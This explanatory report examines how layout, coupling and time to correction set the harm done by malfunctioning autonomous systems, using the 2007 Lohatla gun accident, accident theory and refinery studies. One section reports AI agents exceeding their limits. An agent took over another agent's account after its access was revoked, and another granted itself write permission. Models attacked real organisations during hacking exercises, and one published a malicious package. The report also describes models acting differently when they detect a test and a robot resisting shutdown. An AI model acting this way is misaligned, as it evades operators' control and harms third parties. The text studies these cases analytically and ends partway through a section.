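# How Coupling and Physical Layout Determine the Harm Done When Autonomous Systems Malfunction

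## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task by itself once someone has switched it on. Thermostats, autopilots, missile batteries, and the AI agents that now write and run software all fit this definition. All of them sometimes behave in ways their operators did not intend, and the resulting harm can range from a cold living room to multiple deaths. On one view, the severity depends mostly on the surroundings: what the system could hit, how quickly the trouble spread, and whether anything stopped it in time.

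Anti-aircraft guns in South Africa illustrate the idea. In the mid-1990s Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery, watched a gun go out of control several times during trials at a test range. The people running the trials strung a rope between steel poles on each side of the gun to stop it swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young described this to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, and mentioned no injuries. On 12 October 2007, at an army training centre at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35 mm gun stood at the right-hand end of a row of eight guns, 20 metres apart, each with a crew of four. It swung to its left and fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

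Young's account is one man's memory, and nobody has shown that the gun on the test range had the fault that appeared at Lohatla. If it did, the same fault destroyed only two poles and a rope when nobody was beside the gun, but killed many people when seven crews were to its left.

### The terms

*Malfunction* means any behaviour of a system that its operators did not intend, whether the cause is a broken part, a software error or a wrong classification. A smoke alarm set off by steam from the shower has malfunctioned, though nothing in it is broken. The definition depends on what the operators intended, not on any intention the system might have. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "failure" in nearly the same way.

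*Severity* is how much harm a malfunction does once it has begun. A washing-machine hose that bursts above a basement drain leaves a puddle, while the same hose two floors up ruins the neighbours' ceiling. Probability is how likely the malfunction is, which for the hose depends on things like the age of the rubber. People often confuse the two, and the Lohatla case shows why they should be kept separate. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board of inquiry traced the accident to a mechanical break in the gear that turns the gun, and found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type. An engineer could begin to estimate from that figure how often a gun might run away, but would need a plan of where the crews stood to estimate how many people would die when one did.

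That plan is an example of *layout*, which is where a system stands in relation to people, other machines and, for software, the data and accounts it connects to. A kettle at the back of the worktop and a kettle at the edge, with its cord hanging down beside a toddler, differ only in layout. *Reach* is everything a system could harm from where it stands and with the access it has. A dog on a three-metre lead has a reach of about three metres. The reach of software depends on its permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

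Two things are *tightly coupled* when so little time or space separates them that a fault in one passes to the other before anyone can step in. Cars driving bumper to bumper at motorway speed are tightly coupled, and one hard brake can wreck several of them. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the usual definition: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". Software can also be tightly coupled. One of the cyber agencies' scenarios begins with a small flaw in how several agents hand work to one another. The agents replan over and over, the extra traffic strains the system, and agents further down the line accept the bad output as true.

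An *interlock* makes an action impossible unless a safe condition holds. For example, an interlock shuts off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. An *end-stop* is a physical or electrical limit that keeps a moving part within a set arc, like the stop that limits how far a steering wheel turns. One device can do both jobs. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), Young argued that end-stops would have kept the Lohatla gun inside its arc and also disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems.

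*Time to correction* is the time from the start of a malfunction until a person or a device ends it. For the burst hose, it lasts until somebody turns off the tap. Scharre combines this delay with the hazard of the task and its setting into a measure called damage potential. *Containment* is any measure that limits the harm of a malfunction, whatever its cause, by shrinking reach or shortening the time to correction. A fire door, for example, confines a kitchen fire whether it started in a pan or a plug.

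The claim is attractive because it applies whatever the cause of the malfunction. People can install fire doors without knowing how a fire will start. If the same is true of autonomous systems, operators can limit the damage without first working out why a machine misbehaves or what goal, if any, it was pursuing. How far this is true depends on which of two versions of the claim one is making.

### A weak claim and a strong one

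The weak version is that, for a given fault, layout, coupling and interlocks change the harm greatly. Scharre's example is a self-driving car, which is far less dangerous on a closed track than in streets full of pedestrians. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop made the same point with a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the home of a person who needs care (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). For AI systems that escape their operators' control, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly judges that, other things being equal, restricting a system's capabilities and permissions will probably reduce the severity and duration of the harm. This general claim is close to common sense, but it takes evidence to show that the change in harm is great and which of the three features contributes most to it.

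The strong version of the claim is that the system's intent makes no difference to the harm. This does not follow from the weak version, because a person can believe both that distance saves lives and that a machine trying to reach someone will do more damage than one that merely swings the wrong way. Supporters of the weak version need a series of cases in which the same fault did very different harm in different places. A single pair of cases with the same reach and coupling would refute the strong version if the difference in intent changed the outcome.

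A third claim, between these two, is that intent matters but layout matters more. Many people probably have this claim in mind when they state the strong one. It is the hardest of the three to test because it requires a way to weigh intent against layout.

### What "intent" can mean

Intent has no meaning for a gun mount. A part broke between a selector lever and the gearbox, and the barrels swung. The strong version of the claim is true here, but only trivially, because the gun, unlike its crew, had no intent that could have made a difference.

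Engineers write a missile battery's targeting criteria in advance, and the battery applies them to whatever its radar picks up. In Scharre's account of autonomous weapons, people choose the criteria but not the particular target. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, they were "trying" to hit enemy missiles only in the sense that the software had classed the aircraft as missiles. Even this limited kind of intent affects harm. Scharre notes that, all else equal, a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. A defender of the strong version of the claim can reply that the criteria are just part of the weapon's reach, like the missile's range. This seems fair, because a battery does nothing to get around its limits, such as a locked launcher.

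An AI agent might malfunction by pursuing its task, even when nothing in it is broken. The cyber agencies describe agents as systems that rely on an AI model, typically a large language model, to interpret a situation, make decisions and act through software tools, often towards a goal that the user has only loosely specified. They give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force reboots.

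Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that calling this "intent" is contentious, but they propose a definition and a version of it that an outsider can test on behaviour. An agent intended an outcome of its action if, supposing some other action were guaranteed to bring about that outcome too, the other action would have been just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without a fire, he would have no reason to light it, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, he would still want the fire, so its destruction was a side-effect. Where an agent has several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, Ward and colleagues apply the test to the smallest set of outcomes that would be sufficient, to exclude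 side-effects.

The example illustrates the argument over the strong version of the claim. Whether Alice's car burned depended on where she had parked it, which is a matter of layout, but the fire itself depended on what Bob wanted.

Ward and colleagues' other example, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, is harder to reconcile with the strong version. On their definition, the robot intends every step the job requires, including getting the beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. A gun mount's time to correction depends on how fast the people around it can react, but the coffee robot's may also depend on what it does to stop them.

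Milder versions of this have already been reported. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. In one, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, an agent edited a configuration file to change its own read permission to write permission. In these cases, the agent's reach was no longer what its operators had set. The strong version is harder to defend for agents mainly because it treats layout and intent as separate things, and an agent pursuing a task can alter its own layout.

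The distinction also blurs somewhat from the other side. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the conditions that lead to agent failures under task definition, tools and information. Tools are plainly a matter of reach. Most of an agent's "intent" comes from the task, which a user supplies.

The closest thing so far to a matched pair comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models therefore had much the same reach but behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the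 company was part of the exercise, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python programmers use, and 15 systems installed it.

That seems to refute the strong version of the claim, though the comparison is less clean than it looks. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking on most runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Anthropic found a more reliable difference between models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures measure the probability that harm begins, not its severity. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, which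 supports the claim that layout matters.

Intent is hard to infer even from a complete transcript. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, intention depends on what the agent believes, so if those statements were sincere, the model did not intend to harm anyone real. Anthropic at first accepted roughly this reading and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that assessment after concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

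### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on all this comes from inquiries, counts and experiments, and they are good for different things.

Investigators in an inquiry explain one event, often very well. In the days after Lohatla, Young could not believe that the fault was purely mechanical and suspected the software, but three months later the board of inquiry and the police had both cleared the software. However, a board cannot rerun the morning with the guns 200 metres apart. Boards also tend to be set up after someone has died. ITWeb's readers learned of Young's story about the runaway gun on the test range only after nine people had died somewhere else, and there must be many harmless malfunctions that nobody wrote down, which are the cases needed for comparison.

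Counting incidents can reveal patterns that no single case could. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising 4.9-fold. Most of the harm was small or easy to undo, which they attribute to agents working mainly with code and data, where backups exist. This supports the idea that layout affects harm. But a count doesn't control for other factors, so the rise could reflect more agents in use or more people posting good evidence. Databases built from news reports make malfunctions look more severe than they usually are, because journalists favour novelty and death. The cause of an incident is often unclear as well. One of the worst losses in the X collection came from an agent that misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped an entire drive,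 which looks much more like a misunderstanding than a plan.

An experiment changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so it is the only one of the three that can isolate a cause. Anthropic did this when it edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and re-ran it. Clearer signs that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But experiments are artificial. Critics complain of toy settings and of prompts that push a model towards misconduct, and a model may behave differently once it detects a test. A version of this happened in Anthropic's simulated copy of the incident, where the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation.

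## Accident theory: why coupling and reach should set the harm

The idea that a system's arrangement matters more than the fault that sets off an accident comes largely from Charles Perrow. He began to work it out while advising the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents because of how their parts fit together.

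The accident at Three Mile Island began with a leaky seal. Perhaps a cup of water got into an unrelated system, and two pumps that carried heat away from the reactor stopped. Emergency pumps started, as designed, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag on the control panel covered a light that would have shown this. The reactor then shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but left the core giving off heat. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the valve stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

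All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes, by which time a third of the coolant had escaped. In between, they cut back the emergency water because a gauge reading suggested that a tank was about to overfill, and the standard procedure was to reduce the flow. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course, nobody could reasonably have expected them to know about any of the four faults.

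Perrow generalises from this. A large plant has so many parts that more than one of them is likely to be broken or wrongly set at any moment. If the parts affect one another in ways that nobody has mapped, two or three small faults can combine into something that no designer planned for and no operator recognises. This is interactive complexity. Coupling determines what happens next. If there is slack between the parts, the trouble stays in one place long enough for someone to work out what is going on. If there is none, it spreads to the next part before anyone understands it, and an operator acting on a wrong guess can make it worse. Nobody can list all the possible combinations in advance and guard against them, so given enough time one will cause an accident. Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning that it is inevitable, however rare.

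According to *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies Perrow's definitions to aviation, complexity and coupling do not start an accident by themselves. Something has to go wrong first. In this report's terms, that is the malfunction, and coupling affects what happens after it.

Perrow gave several signs of tight coupling, which John Sammarco, an engineer who tried to turn the theory into measurements, set out in a table. The process cannot wait, so a reactor core needs cooling for days after shutdown. The steps come in a fixed order, as when a spacecraft has to touch down before it cuts its engines. Gardening is more loosely coupled, since weeding can come before or after watering. Only one method leads to the result, whereas a student who misses a course can usually learn the material from another. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, so a car factory that keeps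 no stock of parts stops when one lorry is late. Finally, the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers provided. The crew of an airliner that ditches at sea has only the life rafts on board, but a colleague can step in for a sick lecturer without anyone having planned for it.

The two properties also require opposite ways of running a system. When something unexpected happens, operators need to be able to act at once on their own judgement, but tight coupling requires central control because whatever one operator does immediately changes the situation facing the others. Perrow did not think an organisation could easily provide both.

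Perrow's theory partly concerns severity. He used "incident" for damage that stays within a part or a unit, and "accident" for damage that spreads further and interrupts what the system produces. By these definitions, tight coupling turns incidents into accidents. But he was concerned with damage to the system, and a system can break down completely without hurting anybody. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that his classification covers only how likely accidents are and leaves out the hazard. They note that a refinery is inherently more dangerous than a factory that makes teddy bears. A refinery contains heat, pressure and poison that could escape, and tighter coupling would not add these hazards to a teddy bear factory.

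Three Mile Island shows that a fault can spread through a system without causing comparable harm to people. Tight coupling wrecked the reactor, but when hydrogen exploded about 33 hours into the accident, the building enclosing the reactor contained the blast. The pressure reached half of what the building could withstand. Its designers had made it unusually strong because Harrisburg's airport was close by and an aircraft might crash into it.

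### Damage potential

Scharre's account of autonomous systems brings hazard back into the analysis. He argues that an operator keeps control of such a system by predicting what it will do, so as to use it only where it will work, and by correcting it when the prediction turns out wrong. His measure of damage potential concerns correction. It combines hazard with time to correction, which depends heavily on the kind of control.

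With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, it continues unless the person watching it steps in. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can step in until the task is over, as with a thermostat while the household is away.

A person in the loop may not prevent the first mistake, because the first sign of a fault may be the damage itself, but does stop the second and third. A person on the loop can do the same in principle, but has to notice the fault, understand it and get a command through while the machine keeps running. Scharre writes that at motorway speed in dense traffic, a steering wheel in a self-driving car offers an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control". The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had crews at their consoles. When people are out of the loop, the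 damage may end only when the machine finishes its task or runs out of fuel or ammunition.

Scharre's comparison of four anti-radar weapons holds the fault constant. Suppose all four carry the same seeker, which mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has already picked out, so it could hit a wrong target only if one were nearby at the time. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can still destroy only one. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out. If the same drone needed permission for each shot, it might fire one missile at a wrong target before its controller stopped it.

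The drones were hypothetical, so this thought experiment shows what follows from the definitions more than what happens in wars. Still, it clearly illustrates the weak version of the claim. All four weapons have the same flaw and the same objective, but the harm they could do differs severalfold because they differ in flight time, search area, ammunition and the need for approval.

Scharre adds that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of that type, so an army should add up the damage potential of all the copies in use. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The reach of a software flaw therefore includes the surroundings of every copy.

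### A simple bound on harm

A little arithmetic shows how reach and time to correction combine. This is an illustration and not a formula of Scharre's. Let *N* be the number of people within reach of a machine, *r* the number of harmful actions it takes per second, and *T* the time to correction in seconds. If each action harms at most one person, then

harm ≤ min(*N*, *r* × *T*)

because the machine can harm no more people than are there, and no more than it has time for. Take a machine that performs 10 harmful actions a second.

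| People within reach | Stopped after 0.5 seconds | Stopped after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 2 harmed (reach is the limit) | At most 2 harmed (reach is the limit) |
| 20 | At most 5 harmed (time is the limit) | At most 20 harmed (reach is the limit) |

At ten harmful actions a second, stopping the machine after half a second rather than half a minute spares at least 15 people if 20 are nearby, but makes no difference if only two are. The number of people nearby becomes the limit on harm after *N*/*r* seconds, which is a fifth of a second for two people and two seconds for 20. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to grasp what is happening therefore does not lower the bound in either case, and only changing who is nearby would help. At one harmful action a minute, 20 people would be exposed for 20 minutes before their number became the limit, so any reasonably alert supervisor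 would make a large difference.

The assumptions are rough. At Lohatla a gun fired at most 20 rounds, but 24 people were killed or injured, so some rounds presumably hurt more than one person, and *r* should count people harmed, not shots. *N* can also change as people run away or run in to help. If the fault passes to a second machine, everyone near that machine is within reach too, so tight coupling can increase *N*.

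The formula gives only an upper limit on harm, so its omission of intent does not prove the strong version. A gun that swings at random will probably do much less harm than the limit allows, while one that tracks people may come close to it. An agent that alters its own permissions or resists being switched off also raises the limit by changing *N* and *T*.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues credit Perrow with identifying two properties that raise risk, but call his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). They think Perrow treated coupling as inherent to an industry, when engineers mostly choose it. Nuclear reactions may be tightly coupled by nature, but the plants that use them need not all be alike.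 They suggest the plants looked alike to Perrow because the United States had historically mandated one basic design.

Leveson also disputes the idea that accidents start with something breaking. She and her colleagues use the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software read the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not accounted for the effect of one on the other. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and an accident is a failure to control how its parts interact. Those controls include management and regulation as well as hardware. The crash still counts as a malfunction in the sense used here.

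Perrow and Leveson both think tight coupling is dangerous. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, describes Leveson as addressing the same features as Perrow with more confidence that engineering and better organisation can help, which seems about right. Leveson thinks designers can usually loosen the coupling and still achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of efficiency, and that the real argument is over how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals. Perrow thought some systems could not be loosened enough and that society should give them up.

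Perrow's later writing makes the difference smaller still. In *Normal Accidents*, an article in The Montreal Review, he argued that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because the term applies only where everyone has tried very hard to be safe. His theory therefore doesn't cover the two worst disasters in the history of nuclear power. But he still wanted to abandon plants that nobody could split into smaller, separate units, because of the catastrophe they could cause. That argument rests on reach, and it holds whether an accident comes from bad luck or bad management.

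The most useful reply to Perrow's pessimism is that containment can still work even if he is correct that unforeseen combinations of failures will always occur. Dulac and colleagues make this argument with lifeboats, and it is the same as the argument for fire doors.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow warned that adding safety devices can create accidents that were impossible before, because each new alarm or backup is another part that can fail in its own ways and affect the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In another case, an industrial robot pinned a worker against a pole installed for safety.

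Safeguards can also make people more willing to take risks. The joints of the space shuttle's boosters had a second rubber ring in case the first failed, and the managers who launched Challenger in cold weather in 1986 relied partly on that backup. The first ring then failed and caused the second to fail.

Leveson and colleagues agree with all this as far as it concerns redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and backup systems. A backup protects well against a part that wears out at random but poorly against a design mistake, which the backup may well share. But in their view, redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, and Perrow wrote as if it were the only one. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, separate components, fit interlocks, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. Several of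 these changes make a system simpler.

This answer is persuasive for some of the measures on the list and less so for others. An empty strip of ground between two machines has no parts, so it cannot interact with anything. An interlock has a sensor and wiring that can fail, and workers may bypass it if it slows them down. The more machinery a containment measure adds, the more Perrow's warning seems to apply to it.

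Even an order to stop can be dangerous if the surroundings are tightly coupled. On an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. This is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is usually empty, so the pilot can circle and try again. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be free to break off landings, so they propose changing the procedures or the runways to make room for it.

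### Organisations with good records

In the late 1980s and 1990s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others set out to answer Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, chiefly two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the managers of an electricity grid and firefighting teams. All did hazardous work and seemed to have very few disasters. The researchers put this down to habits such as worrying about small failures, learning from near misses and letting the people who know most make decisions in a crisis. If such organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, then accidents are not inevitable, and what people do matters more than Perrow allowed.

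The researchers studied only organisations with good records. This cannot show that the organisations' habits produced those records, because organisations with bad records might have the same habits. Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the label "highly reliable" distinguishes some organisations from others. Roberts applied it to any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not, and they find it hard to think of one that would be allowed to stay open if it did not meet that standard. They add that landings on aircraft carriers have a fairly high accident rate.

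Their main objection is that the good safety records are evidence for the importance of coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with few and controlled handovers between them, gave different kinds of flight different airspace, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it causes harm. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft in bad weather.

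If every safe system turns out on inspection to have been loosely coupled, this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove. Perrow admitted to the same problem in a footnote. He wrote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, and that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme that had grown out of the cases themselves. Leveson and colleagues argue for judging coupling from the design of a particular system before looking at its accidents. Their account of air traffic control meets that standard, since anyone can see the sectors and the spacing on a chart.

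Perrow's own classification often does not match the accident record. He placed nuclear weapons, aircraft and space missions among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and manufacturing among the safer ones. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, airliners rarely crash, spacecraft designers favour loosely coupled designs, and chemical plants have many accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the record of US nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis, expecting it to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, and concluded that it strongly supported the theory. But his evidence was a series of near misses, which Leveson and colleagues point out can be read as signs of either luck or a well-defended system.

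### The attempt to measure it

Critics have complained since the 1980s that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring either of his two properties. The geographer Robert Kates called Perrow's examples "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". Frederick Wolf made the first serious attempt to quantify the properties, in a 2000 doctoral dissertation and then in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001).

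Sammarco describes how the test worked. Wolf took 36 refineries and their records from 1992 to 1997. To measure complexity, he treated each refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes, with nodes where operators monitor and control things like flow, pressure and temperature. He then multiplied together the number of possible states of every parameter at every node in every process:

*C* = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ *Q*ᵢⱼₖ

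where *Q*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of states that parameter *k* can take at node *j* of process *i*. The result is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. To see how fast it grows, suppose that each node has three parameters and that each can be low, normal or high. One node has 27 possible states, two have 729, and ten have about 206 trillion, far more than anyone could test or learn to recognise.

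Wolf judged coupling by the type of production. He classed continuous processes as tighter, since they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch or semi-continuous ones as looser. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions, as Perrow's theory implies.

It is the best quantitative support the theory has, but it has weak points. Sammarco mainly objects that a single label for the whole manufacturing process is a very coarse measure of coupling. The complexity index also rises with every node, so refineries with high scores tend to be big, and big refineries have more places to leak. The index also does not carry over to other industries. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) tried to build measures for software. He had 32 people operate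 a simulated lighting system in a simpler and a more complex version. They found the complex version less predictable and harder to observe, and five of his 15 measures tracked their ratings. This matters for time to correction, because people are slower to stop a system they cannot follow. But he measured complexity, not coupling.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, then looked at where tight coupling comes from. He examined 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. A link that strong would arise by chance about one time in 100. He suggested that managers can make a plant tightly coupled by cutting its budget, whatever its physical layout. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a companion study of 70 refineries over the same years, also linked resources to injury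 rates, but found no significant link between either outcome and capital spending on health, environment and safety. Perrow might have expected this result, but it could also mean that the refineries with the worst records were spending the most to catch up.

The larger limit for judging severity is that Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions without measuring the harm they did. Those counts were all he needed to test the theory, but a refinery that leaked gas over an empty marsh would have scored the same as one that leaked the same amount next to a housing estate.

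## The inquiry into the Lohatla gun accident of 2007

Wolf's refinery figures do not show who was standing near each leak. That information exists for the Lohatla accident because Mosiuoa Lekota, then South Africa's defence minister, described the firing line to parliament four days later.

The soldiers belonged to an anti-aircraft regiment that had arrived at the training centre a month earlier and had practised without ammunition. They first used live rounds on the morning of 12 October. Their eight guns stood side by side, 20 metres apart, facing north towards ground targets 1.5 to 2 km away. Lekota said the spacing was "for instructional purposes". Another battery had run the same exercise two days before, and each of the eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds. The layout was just as dangerous that day, but nobody had a reason to notice because no gun fired out of control.

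The guns have two settings. On "electric", the barrels are free to move, and a computer keeps them within boundaries the crew chose beforehand. On "manual", the crew points the gun at the target and clamps the barrels in place. All eight guns were on manual.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other seven went on firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew started again, the repaired gun swung left and fired the fatal burst of explosive shells along the row, all from one barrel. Lekota told parliament that the shells struck everyone from the right and that survivors had lost right hands or right legs, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

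Seven crews, or 28 people, were to the left of that gun. If all 24 of the dead and injured belonged to those crews, the burst hit six out of every seven people in its path, close to the upper limit that reach sets on harm, as worked out earlier. Technicians or instructors may have been among the casualties, which would lower the proportion a little. Explosive shells can injure people without hitting them directly, which helps explain how so few shells hurt so many. Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007) reported that two of the soldiers Lekota visited in hospital had shrapnel wounds.

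### What the board found

The army's board of inquiry, under the retired major general Johan Jooste, had to establish the cause, settle any questions of liability and recommend how to prevent another accident. Lekota announced its findings on 25 January 2008. On gun 124, the link between the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken. Judging by its name, the lever probably switches the gearbox between a hand crank and a motor.

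The announcement, as Semono reported it, did not explain how this break could make a clamped gun move. The lever may have been at "hand" while the gearbox was still connected to the motor, which would resemble the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. But this is a guess, and it does not explain why the clamp failed to hold.

The board's technical committee, engineers and scientists from outside the army, learned that a pin had already failed on a 35 mm gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure or supplied instructions for correcting the problem or maintaining the pin. Lekota would not name the company. Nobody on the South African side knew whether the earlier failure had killed anyone.

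Scharre's warning about shared flaws concerned software, but at Lohatla a mechanical part had a similar effect. If chance alone decided which ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, the probability that a row of eight guns would include at least one of them is

1 − C(38, 8) / C(48, 8) ≈ 0.87

where C(*n*, 8) is the number of ways to pick eight guns from *n*. So about seven rows in eight would have contained a gun with a sheared pin. Far fewer would have ended in deaths, since most of the ten guns had not run away as far as anyone has reported. The pin was evidently not enough by itself, and the jam or the repair may have contributed. Still, a planner who had known about the pins would have had to assume that one gun in the row was faulty without knowing which.

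### The "robot" that was set on manual

Many people outside South Africa heard a different story. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that a "computer gremlin" had taken over the gun, one of five in the position. In their account, it swung through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while a female officer tried but failed to shut it down.

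Lekota's statement replaced nearly all of this, but the earlier version kept spreading. Two days after he spoke, the gadget site Gizmodo ran the headline "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9". lemonodor's *A Taste Of The Future* (2007) compared the two versions and made fun of Gizmodo. Other writers mixed the two. In The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), the gun fires for an eighth of a second and then stops because it has run out of ammunition, although each magazine could hold 137 rounds. Techland, a blog of *Time* magazine, described "robotic cannons" that could find their own targets. Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) appeared a week after the minister's statement.

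The word "robot" had some basis, since the gun can track aircraft, fire and reload with nobody touching it. But it was not doing any of this on 12 October, and both the board and the police cleared the software. The accident is therefore good evidence about layout, but not about how automatic targeting behaves.

At least one expert doubted the software story from the start. Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, said it was "not a robot gone out of control", as quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He thought a jammed shell had set off the ammunition and the blast had spun the turret. This theory was also wrong, though closer to what happened. MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in 'Robotic rampage'?* (2007) concluded that the mere presence of automation changes how people argue about an accident.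 In this case, writers argued over whether a computer was at fault, but none of these reports discussed why seven crews had been standing in a line beside the gun.

Even the official numbers do not quite fit together. Lekota's written statement has one barrel firing 15 to 20 shells in under a second, and his spoken version has it doing so in an eighth of a second. By January 2008 Engelbrecht was attributing to him a 90-degree swing and eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second:

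| Burst from one barrel | Time it needs at 550 rounds a minute | Time in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 shells | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds | Under a second, or an eighth of a second |
| 8 shells | 0.9 seconds | 2 seconds |

In an eighth of a second, one barrel would fire a single shell. Each account would be consistent if their durations were swapped, so someone may have mixed up two sets of notes. Alternatively, both barrels may have fired, in which case 15 to 20 shells would have been fired in about a second.

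The discrepancy matters little for the question of harm, because even by the longest estimate the burst lasted about two seconds. Early reports described an officer struggling with the controls, which could hardly have happened in that time, and even a supervisor with a finger on a stop button would have had to react very quickly. Nothing published explains why the gun stopped when it did.

### The geometry of the row

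The findings Lekota announced cover the gun but not the row it stood in. The following inference is based on his figures and school geometry, and no inquiry has endorsed it.

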